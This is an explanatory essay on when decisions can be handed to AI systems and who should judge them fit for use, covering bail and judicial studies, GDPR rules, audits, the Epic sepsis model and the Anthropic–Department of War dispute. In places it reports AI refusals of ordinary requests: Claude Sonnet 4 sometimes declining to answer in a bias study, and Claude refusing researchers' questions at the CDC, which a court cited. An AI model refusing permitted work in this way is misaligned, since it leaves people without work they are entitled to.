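One answer is to review only the cases most likely to be wrong. Schneier suggests that machines could apply the rules we settle on and "kick the hard cases back to us". Suppose the benefits system makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, and 10 of them are among the 100 cases it marks as uncertain. The error rate in those 100 cases is 10%, so even the reviewer who catches a tenth of errors saves an average of £50 per case. On the other 900 she would save less than £6 per case. This only works if the system marks the right cases, and the 10 errors in the unmarked cases would go through unreviewed.

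The rule ignores correct decisions that a reviewer wrongly changes. Suppose the better reviewer also overturns 1% of the system's correct outputs, at the same cost of £5,000 each. Those mistakes cost £49 a case (98% × 1% × £5,000) and reduce her saving from £60 to £11, which no longer covers the £20. This is a realistic worry, because Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the American bail judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it.

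The rule also leaves out who bears the loss. The agency pays the £20, but the claimant may bear most of the £5,000, so an agency that counts only its own costs will review too few decisions. Some claimants also have a legal right to a human decision, or to reasons they can challenge, even when a review would cost more than it is expected to save.

### Calculation and judgement

In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements back into questions. He was dismayed that some psychiatrists saw it as a step towards automated therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that we should not give computers certain tasks even if they can do them. The AI pioneer John McCarthy had asked what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer, and Weizenbaum called the question itself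 an obscenity. In his view a computer can decide, by calculating an answer, but choosing takes judgement, which comes from living a human life among other people. He thought a computer's intelligence would always be alien to human concerns.

No experiment could refute this argument, because it would apply even to a computer whose sentences were as good as the best judge's. Someone who cares only about getting the right sentence will therefore find it unconvincing. It is more persuasive to anyone who thinks a defendant deserves to be judged by someone who can understand what prison is like.

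The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith makes a narrower case in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He calls what present computers do, including machine learning, "reckoning". He uses "judgement" to mean careful thought by someone who is committed to getting the world right and takes responsibility for acting well in it. Suppose a benefits system records that a woman lives with a partner because she shares an address with a man, but the man is her brother and she is sleeping on his sofa. An official with judgement would care whether the label was true and would drop it if it wasn't. Smith fears that people will use reckoning for work that needs judgement, or will come to expect nothing better than reckoning from one another. He doesn't claim that machines could never exercise judgement.

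A current language model might well spot the problem if it read the woman's letter. Smith could reply that raising the right doubt is different from caring about the answer. But the agency, and probably the woman, would first want to know how often the model raises that doubt, and how often a tired official with 60 more files to read does.

*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) makes an objection that depends less on the machine's inner workings. It argues that any person or computer can put words on a page, but that making them a legitimate act of legal interpretation takes "something more", which supporters of language models haven't plausibly explained. A judge's ruling binds people partly because of how she came to hold office and who can overrule her, so a model could write the same ruling without having her authority.

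### How good human decisions are

The case for delegation starts from how inconsistent people are. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a well-known example, a 2011 study of parole hearings by Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso. The share of favourable rulings fell steadily through each session and recovered after the judges' meal breaks. The study probably overstates the effect of hunger, because the order of the cases was not random. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard pointed out in the same year that prisoners without lawyers, who tend to do worse, usually came last before a break. There is other evidence of inconsistency, such as the work Wills cites showing that the order of the evidence can sway even judges.

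*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) tested whether an algorithm could make better bail decisions than judges. In New York City, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. At the time, state law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant wouldn't come back to court, so the algorithm had a single, well-defined outcome to predict. The researchers trained it on past cases.

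Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if a judge had released them. The researchers could get around this because some judges are stricter than others, although they see similar defendants. They started with the people whom lenient judges had released, whose later behaviour was on record. The algorithm then picked the riskiest of them for jail until it had jailed as many as a stricter judge would. The researchers could then compare its choices with the stricter judge's results.

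In the researchers' simulation of a citywide policy, the algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without more crime. Crime here mostly meant failing to appear in court. The researchers also built a model that predicted what the judges would do, and it made better decisions than the judges did. This suggests that when judges departed from their usual pattern, much of the difference was noise rather than insight into the defendant.

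The New York results came from a simulation, and a later study was less favourable. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial in Wisconsin that gave judges a risk score in randomly chosen cases. The score did not make their decisions about cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judges with the score or with a language model would have made the decisions worse. The Wisconsin score was a much simpler tool than the New York algorithm, which may explain some of the difference. An algorithm that does well on one target in one city may not do well on other targets or in other cities.

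### Language models as judges

A bail algorithm predicts one thing, whereas a language model can read a whole case and write a judgment. *Judge AI* (Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, 2025) repeated an experiment that earlier researchers had run on 31 US federal judges, to test how OpenAI's GPT-4o would decide an appeal. The case came from the international war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. It had four versions, which varied whether the defendant came across as sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent.

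GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy. Sympathy influenced the judges, while precedent had much less effect on them. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment behaved like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran then tried to make the model decide more like a judge, for instance by telling it to consider sympathy or to predict how a panel of judges would rule, but it kept treating sympathy as legally irrelevant.

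It isn't obvious which of them decided better. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude wrote for Posner and Saran and they lightly edited, suggests that experienced judges depart from the rules when following them would be unjust. On that view, the model, like a student, follows the rules too closely. Claude's draft also proposed using AI where human emotion might cloud judgement, but Posner and Saran added in brackets that they doubted there were many such cases.

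The researchers have since repeated the test on newer models with a different case. *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klerman, 2023) had studied how judges choose which state's law applies to a dispute. The French news report *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* describes an invented car accident case that was put to 61 federal judges and later to GPT-5. If the case was in Wyoming, a fixed rule required the law of the state where the accident happened. In South Dakota, a looser standard called for the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which the researchers took to be the state where both parties lived.

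GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in 100% of cases and the judges in 52%, according to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, o4-mini 79%, Llama 4 Maverick 75%, and GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout 50% each. Not every language model therefore follows rules strictly, and a court that relied on GPT-4.1 would have been right about as often as if it had chosen at random.

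Posner and Saran again defend the judges because people can depart from a rule that would lead to a bad decision, but this defence is less convincing here. Sympathy for one side had no significant effect on the judges this time, and University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on a lecture Posner gave in 2026, mentions that they sometimes made factual or legal errors. Some of their departures may have been wise, but a rate of 52% looks more like confusion. However, the "correct" answer in South Dakota was the researchers' own reading of a vague standard, so a judge who read it differently was not necessarily wrong.

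A perfect score on one invented accident is also weak evidence of how well a model handles law in general. On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, the best of 149 models scored 88.56% in October 2026, according to Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*. These tests supply the facts, whereas a trial judge often has to decide which witness to believe.

Sentences can't be checked against a known correct answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did. The researchers used the judges' average as a stand-in for the unknown correct sentence. The models came closer to it than the judges did, which the researchers took as a sign that models could be more accurate. But a machine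 that always gave the judges' average would score perfectly on this measure. If judges as a group punish some crime too harshly, that machine would repeat the mistake every time.

Models have biases of their own. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five models for the halo effect, in which people judge someone more favourably because of their prestige, and for a tendency to see victims as more virtuous because they are victims. Compared with people, the models showed a weaker halo effect but a stronger tendency to idealise victims. Results varied between models and between runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes refused to answer.

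Posner's lecture raises a further problem that bears on the right to reasons. A model can produce a plausible legal argument, but it isn't clear that the argument led to its decision. Posner points out that human judges also give reasons that differ from their real ones. But a higher court can question a judge's reasoning and expect her to change how she decides the next case. When a case could go either way, Posner said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

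### What data protection law allows

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for decisions that use sensitive data, including health data such as chest scans.

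In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to escape Article 22 by having a person sign off whatever the machine recommends. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated scores predicting whether people would repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had worked the score out. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the details as a trade secret, and it argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

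The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the bank could not have explained the score. The hospital tool's urgency score could likewise count as a decision if staff always followed it and the wait was long enough to affect patients significantly. In a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how a company actually used their data to reach such a result, and that a formula alone is not enough.

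The UK has since relaxed its version of these rules. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Organisations may now let a machine alone make most significant decisions, even if none of the old exceptions applies. They must tell people about the decisions and let them comment, contest the outcome and get a human to intervene. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, so a hospital has less freedom than a lender. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no human had "meaningful" involvement, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. UK courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account, but it does not bind them.

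### When the law gives an official discretion

Public bodies face an older limit as well. When a statute gives an official discretion, the official has to exercise it, and English courts can quash a decision if she let someone else make it or followed a policy blindly. (This is separate from "non-delegable duties", which concern who must pay for harm.)

In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), a company wanted to dig gravel on farmland. The housing minister refused permission because his policy was to refuse such applications whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had, in practice, made the decision. An official who refuses every claim that a computer marks for refusal would be open to the same challenge.

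Officials can still use general rules. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), the House of Lords accepted that a department handling many applications may develop a firm policy, so long as it will listen to anyone with something new to say. A benefits agency could probably treat a computer's recommendation much like such a policy, if officials read what claimants send in and are free to depart from the recommendation. Parliament can also remove the problem by authorising the computer to decide, as it did for social security in 1998.

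Australian government guidance turns the principle into questions for the system's designers. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Accountability* asks agencies to consider whether the AI fits the scope of the official's discretion, whether it ensures that she considers everything the law requires, and whether she can override it. It also asks what records the agency will keep of her reasoning at each point that calls for discretion. If the file shows only that she clicked "approve", the agency will find it hard to convince a court that she exercised her discretion.

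## Choosing who decides that a system is fit for use

Choosing who decides whether a system is fit for use is hard, largely because the people who know the system best usually have a stake in the answer. The engineers who built it, for example, work for the company that sells it. An official who clicks "approve" on every case has the legal power to decide but may have no idea whether the system works.

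### Five criteria for a judge

A trustworthy judge of an AI system needs five things:

1. Competence: the judge can tell a good test from a bad one, and a right output from a wrong one.
2. Access: the judge can examine whatever the question depends on, such as the test results, the model or the hospital's own scans.
3. Independence: the judge doesn't gain from one answer rather than the other.
4. Power to stop the use: if the judge finds a serious fault, people have to act on it.
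5. Something to lose by being wrong: a careless judgement costs the judge money, a licence or a reputation.

A judge can be independent and still have something to lose, as long as the stake depends on being right and not on saying yes. The judge should stand to lose both for approving a bad system and for rejecting or delaying a good one. The public will blame a regulator for approving a scan tool that misses cancers, but hardly anyone will notice the cancers that a good tool would have caught while it waited for approval. This will tend to make the regulator too cautious.

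| Party | Competence | Access | Independence | Power to stop the use | Something to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | High on the system, low on local conditions | Full access to the system, little to the workplace | Low | High: can withhold or withdraw it | Sales and reputation, but admitting a fault also costs sales |
| Deployer | High on the workplace, often low on testing | Full access to local data, little to the model | Medium: may want the savings | High within its own organisation | High |
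| Individual expert | High on the case at hand | Usually only the output | Medium: depends on the employer | One output at a time | High: licence and reputation |
| Independent assessor | High on testing | Whatever others grant | Medium to high: depends on who pays | Usually low | Reputation, sometimes little else |
| Regulator | Mixed: often short of specialists | Can often demand it | High from the developer, lower from politicians | High | Little money, some public blame |

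These ratings describe what is typical, and a particular party may do better or worse. For example, a large hospital with its own statisticians could test a tool more competently than a small audit firm. But no party does well on all five. Access and independence are especially hard to combine, because outsiders can generally inspect a system's internals only with its owners' agreement.

The invented hospital should therefore divide the judgment of its scan tool among several parties rather than look for one perfect judge. It could ask an independent assessor whether the tool is reliable, and give the assessor the developer's test records and a set of local scans. The regulator decides which uses are lawful, and the hospital's lawyer can check that the plan stays within them. The hospital's managers would decide, together with its radiologists and patients, whether the tool is appropriate.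 The hospital would go ahead only if the tool were judged reliable and appropriate and the planned use lawful.

This arrangement will also block some good systems. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of the three judges wrongly rejects 10% of the systems that are fit for use. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will approve only about 73% of the fit systems (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and the hospital will turn away the other 27%. Rejecting that many may be reasonable for tools that could miss cancers, but it would be silly for tools that schedule meetings.

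Splitting the decision also risks recreating the problem of many hands, so one person, such as the medical director, should sign the final decision.

### The developer's figures and the hospital's

Developers know the most about a system, but they also have the clearest interest in judging it fit for use. A well-known example of what can go wrong is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic, a US company that sells medical records software, built the model and offered it to its hospital customers, and hundreds adopted it.

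Epic reported that the model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine and measured an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis (67%). It still raised alerts for 6,971 stays (18%), and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

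Doctors already suspected sepsis in many of the patients the model did catch. Wong and colleagues found that the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time. It flagged about 38 patients for each one an alert might have helped.

Epic objected that the researchers had left out the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. Part of the gap may also come from how each side defined sepsis, because doctors have several definitions and a model can look better on one than on another. Hospitals still can't safely rely on Epic's figures. If the model needs local tuning, no hospital can know how well it works there until someone has tested it there.

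Later research found that the model also performed poorly outside Michigan. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the model with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version used the same fixed weights at every hospital, whereas the new one learns from each hospital's own records. In 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported a test of the new version on 227,091 hospital stays at four large US health systems.

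| Version | Who tested it | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Epic | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| 1 | Wong and colleagues, at Michigan Medicine | 0.63 |
| 1 | Outside researchers at various hospitals | 0.47 to 0.83 |
| 2 | Researchers at four US health systems | 0.82 to 0.92 |

The second version looks much better, but the researchers still found large differences between institutions and many alerts, only a small share of which pointed to real sepsis. A model can have a high AUC and still raise mostly false alarms when few patients have the condition, as with the hospital's scan tool. The researchers advised each hospital to run its own test and find ways to silence unnecessary alerts.

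Most health AI doesn't get this much outside attention. The review *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* found external or multicentre validation in only 15 (5.5%) of the records it examined in detail, so a hospital that asks for independent results will often find none.

### Effective challenge inside the deployer

Banks faced this problem before most hospitals did, because they have long used statistical models to decide whom to lend to and how much money to hold in reserve. In 2011 the Federal Reserve, one of the main US bank regulators, issued guidance called SR 11-7. Its central idea was "effective challenge", critical analysis by objective and informed people who can find a model's limits and get it changed. The Federal Reserve thought this depended on those people's incentives, competence and influence.

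A reviewer needs competence, incentive and influence to challenge a model effectively. Suppose a bank's lending team builds a model that predicts which borrowers will default, and an analyst elsewhere in the bank notices that the team trained it only on years when interest rates were low. She has the competence to see the problem, but she has little incentive to raise it if her bonus depends on how many loans the bank makes. She also has no influence if she can only send a memo that the head of lending is free to ignore.

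These conditions are close to the five criteria, but they apply to people inside the organisation that uses the model. An insider can see local data every day and object before the bank commits itself, but she is less independent than an outsider because she and the head of lending have the same chief executive.

In April 2026 the regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2. They kept effective challenge, which they now describe as the work of people with expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change. Under the new guidance, banks should normally validate a model before they first use it. If an urgent need makes that impossible, they should consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

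The regulators also expect banks to validate models they buy, even when the seller keeps the code or data secret. They suggest that a bank learn what it can about the model's design and development data, then compare the model's outputs with what actually happens.

The new guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, though they can still act against unlawful or unsafe practices. It also leaves out generative AI, such as chatbots, and AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. The Federal Reserve says these are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to work out suitable controls.

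That is understandable, since regulators who write detailed rules for a new technology may have to rewrite them within a year. But it means the guidance does not cover the systems that banks are likely to find hardest to test. The regulators plan to ask for information about generative and agentic AI, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

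The hospital could use the same idea without the bureaucracy. It might name one statistician and one radiologist who had no part in choosing the scan tool, give them a month with it, and agree in advance that the purchase can't go ahead over their objection. The advance agreement matters most, because even a brave statistician will find it hard to stop the tool after the hospital has announced it and trained its staff.

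### When EU law requires an outside assessor

The EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems to show that the systems meet certain standards before selling them, a process called conformity assessment. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, this process doesn't involve an outside inspector.

For example, a developer of software that screens job applicants or scores people's credit assesses its own product. It checks its quality management and technical documents against the Act, signs a declaration that the system complies, and adds a CE mark. National authorities can later inspect the system and order the developer to fix or withdraw it.

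Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, have stricter rules. Their developers can do the assessment themselves only if they have fully followed recognised technical standards. Otherwise they need a "notified body", an organisation that a national authority has approved to test products and issue certificates.

AI in a product already covered by EU safety law usually goes through that product's existing checks. The hospital's scan tool would fall under medical device law, which generally requires an outside assessor, called a notified body, to check software that helps diagnose serious illness. A cancer detector therefore gets an outside check that a hiring system does not, even though a bad hiring system could keep thousands of people out of work.

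The developer normally chooses the notified body and pays its fees. When a notified body assesses a system under the AI Act's own procedure, it gets the technical documents and the data used for training and testing. It can ask for more tests or run them itself. If all other reasonable methods have failed, it can demand access to the trained model. It can refuse to issue a certificate, which keeps the system off the market, and it can later suspend or withdraw a certificate it has issued.

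A notified body does well on competence, access and power, but depends for income on the companies it assesses. Self-assessment is less independent, but it is cheaper and quicker, and there may not be enough qualified assessors to examine every system. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules until December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Even a strict notified body can answer only part of the hospital's question. It judges the product the developer plans to sell across Europe, and it won't know about this hospital's old scanners or waiting list.

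### Audit laws in California and Illinois

In the United States, some state legislators have tried to establish outside bodies to evaluate AI systems. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney proposed it in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. Each body would have written its own plan for testing and monitoring, subject to the attorney general's approval. Developers could have chosen whether to seek certification, and from which body. A developer whose model was certified would have gained some legal protection if someone sued over an injury.

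The private bodies could have withdrawn a certificate, which would have ended the developer's legal protection but would not have taken the model off the market. Competition between the bodies is both the most attractive and the most worrying part of the plan. It might lead them to find better tests, which would be useful because nobody yet knows the best way to examine a powerful model, but it might also make them lenient, because developers would be their customers. The attorney general could have revoked a body's licence for poor work, but only after finding out about it.

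In its 2025 form, AB 1405, another California bill from that year, would make people who carry out AI audits required by state law enrol with a state agency. It would also set rules on conflicts of interest and give the public a way to report misconduct by auditors. It wouldn't require any system to be audited, appoint or pay auditors, or let them stop a system from being used. But a register could be useful, because a hospital would find it hard to tell a serious audit firm from one that merely sells certificates.

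Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. A yearly audit is good for checking procedures, such as whether a company follows its own safety plan, but less good for checking models, because a developer may release several between audits. If developers choose and pay their auditors, as companies usually do for financial audits, the auditors will have a reason to keep them happy. The auditors' access will matter just as much, since an auditor who sees only written policies can't tell whether a model is safe. An audit report doesn't stop anything unless a regulator, a court or the company's board acts on it.

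### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and that Anthropic committed to doing this whether or not others did. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised that his company would match the commitment.

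Embedding evaluators inside companies could largely solve the problem of access. An embedded evaluator can watch a model develop and ask engineers about odd results, whereas an outsider may get only a few days with a finished version. But the companies promised this access voluntarily, so they can still decide whom to let in and on what terms, and they can end the arrangement. The evaluators have no legal power to stop a release. Their influence will depend on whether they can publish their findings without the company's permission and whether the company cares about the embarrassment.

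Evaluators who share an office with engineers for a year may also come to think like them. Bank regulators, who have long placed examiners inside large banks, face the same risk. One remedy is to rotate the evaluators, though each new one will need time to learn how the company works.

Later that month Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so it gives the auditor no power to block a model. It also leaves the companies in a strong position to decide who the auditor is, what the auditor sees and who pays. Such an auditor could still be useful, because directors who receive a written warning can't easily claim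 later that they didn't know.

### Who checks the assessors

Someone must also decide whether an assessor is fit for its job. In the EU, national authorities approve and monitor notified bodies, but a scandal over breast implants shows that a certificate can still mean little. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled implants with cheap industrial silicone while it held a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body. TÜV had announced its inspections of the company's quality system in advance. In 2017 the EU Court of Justice held that the law at the time did not generally require notified bodies to make surprise inspections or test the devices. EU rules on medical devices adopted the same year require surprise visits.

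The best evidence on how to get honest assessments comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire outside auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised experiment that compared this system with a reformed one. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke. When the researchers had the measurements repeated, they found that 59% did.

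In the reformed system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements without warning. The auditors became 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory had met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

The researchers introduced these changes together, so it is hard to know how much each one helped. AI is also harder to measure than smoke, because honest evaluators might use different tests and reach different views of the same model, whereas honest inspectors with working instruments should get similar readings from the same chimney. Random assignment needs a large pool of qualified assessors, which may not exist for the most advanced models.

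Still, most of the reforms would carry over. Hospitals could pay into a shared fund that chose assessors for the tools they buy, so that developers didn't choose their own. The fund could have a second team repeat one assessment in ten, without telling assessors in advance which one, so that they had a reason to do all ten properly. A third team wouldn't need to check the second, as long as outsiders could repeat its work if they doubted it.

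### When the developer and the user disagree

The concern so far has been that a developer will overstate what its product can do. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had a dispute with a developer that claimed less for its product than the department wanted. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives a detailed history of the dispute, based mostly on uncontested facts.

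The department had used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. Only the contract enforced these limits. Anthropic couldn't see what the department asked the model to do and had no technical way to stop it.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei told the department that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to deal with, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than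 the user intended.

The weapons objection concerned reliability, while the surveillance objection was largely about whether a lawful use would be appropriate. A clause that permits all lawful uses settles neither question.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to accept. When it refused, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared it a "supply chain risk", a label that Congress had created mainly to guard against sabotage and spying.

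The department's best argument is about who should control the armed forces. Its leaders answer to an elected president and to Congress, whereas Anthropic's answer to its shareholders and directors. Commanders also need tools they can rely on without waiting for a supplier's permission. Emil Michael, a senior department official, said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the department call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier of mission-critical AI creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

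The department could add that it tests each new Claude model before approving it for operations, so it doesn't have to take anyone's word about reliability, and that it knows far more about warfare than Anthropic does.

Anthropic's best argument is that having military authority doesn't mean knowing how a model will behave. Amodei wrote that the company's limits came from its knowledge of "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that it wasn't second-guessing how the department ran its operations. A general may have the legal right to use an autonomous weapon against enemy soldiers, but that right doesn't make the model less likely to mistake farmers for soldiers.

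There is also reason to take Anthropic's claim more seriously than Epic's figures. Developers normally gain by saying that their products work, but Anthropic risked an agreement worth up to $200 million by telling a large customer that its product wasn't good enough. This isn't conclusive, because Anthropic also sells itself as a careful company, and it said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". A company with those values might refuse even if its tests were encouraging.

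Each side has a good case on the question it is best placed to answer. The department should decide which lawful operations to carry out, and Anthropic should be free to say what its model can't do and to refuse to sell it for that purpose. They lacked a judge of reliability whom both could accept, such as an assessor with a security clearance who could test Claude in realistic military scenarios and show both sides the results. Better test results wouldn't have settled the surveillance dispute, which is a question for Congress.

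If they still disagreed, the department could have bought a model from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. But switching wouldn't have settled whether a model was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, because other companies' silence on the subject is not evidence that their models are ready for that use.

### How the litigation stands

Anthropic sued in two courts, because the department had relied on two statutes. On 27 August 2026 the California court ruled for the company on most of its claims. The statute in that case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and the judge found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would do so. She also held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no fair chance to respond beforehand. She stressed that the department remained free to choose another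 supplier.

By then, the government's technical case had largely failed. A four-page memo had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The company showed that it cannot access a model after handing it over, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the department under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law covers risks from "any person", so the majority did not require hostile intent. The majority thought the way Anthropic trains Claude could restrict military operations even if the company can't touch the model afterwards. It also concluded that the department acted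 because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the dissenting judge thought this law, too, required malicious intent.

According to Steptoe, the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and on Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would break its terms. Both incidents look weaker as evidence in the California judge's account. The refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had apparently raised a question about the military operation with a contractor, but Amodei told the department that the company had no objection.

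The department feared that Claude would refuse to act when it should, while Anthropic feared that it would act when it shouldn't. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas said at a hearing in May that "the model is still unpredictable". Unpredictability is a fair reason for a buyer to be careful, but it applies to every company's language models, and it is also a good reason not to let one fire a weapon by itself.

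The ruling could make developers less candid. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials warn that companies can't keep promises about safety if any safeguard the department dislikes may get them excluded. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government might now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. A developer that expects punishment for saying "our model isn't ready for this" has a strong reason to keep quiet, and the user loses a warning from the people who know the model best. Supporters of the ruling can reply that a supplier may still give the warning if it leaves the final decision to the department.

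On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant the request because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

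For now, the department can keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts under one statute, but the California court's injunction blocks the wider ban it imposed under the other. Neither court had to decide whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

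## Assessing a system in the place where it will be used

Whoever judges a system needs a procedure to follow. A sensible one has seven steps:

1. State the purpose and the cases the system will handle.
2. Ask the supplier for evidence, and record what is missing.
3. Test the system on local cases.
4. Compare the results with an acceptable error rate that was fixed before anyone saw them.
5. Write down the decision and who made it.
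6. Keep checking samples of the output once the system is in use.
7. Fix in advance what will trigger a stop or a new assessment.

Surveyors already have to do much of this. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) is a professional body whose members value, inspect and measure land and buildings. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) sets out RICS's rules on AI, which have bound members and RICS-regulated firms worldwide since 9 March 2026.

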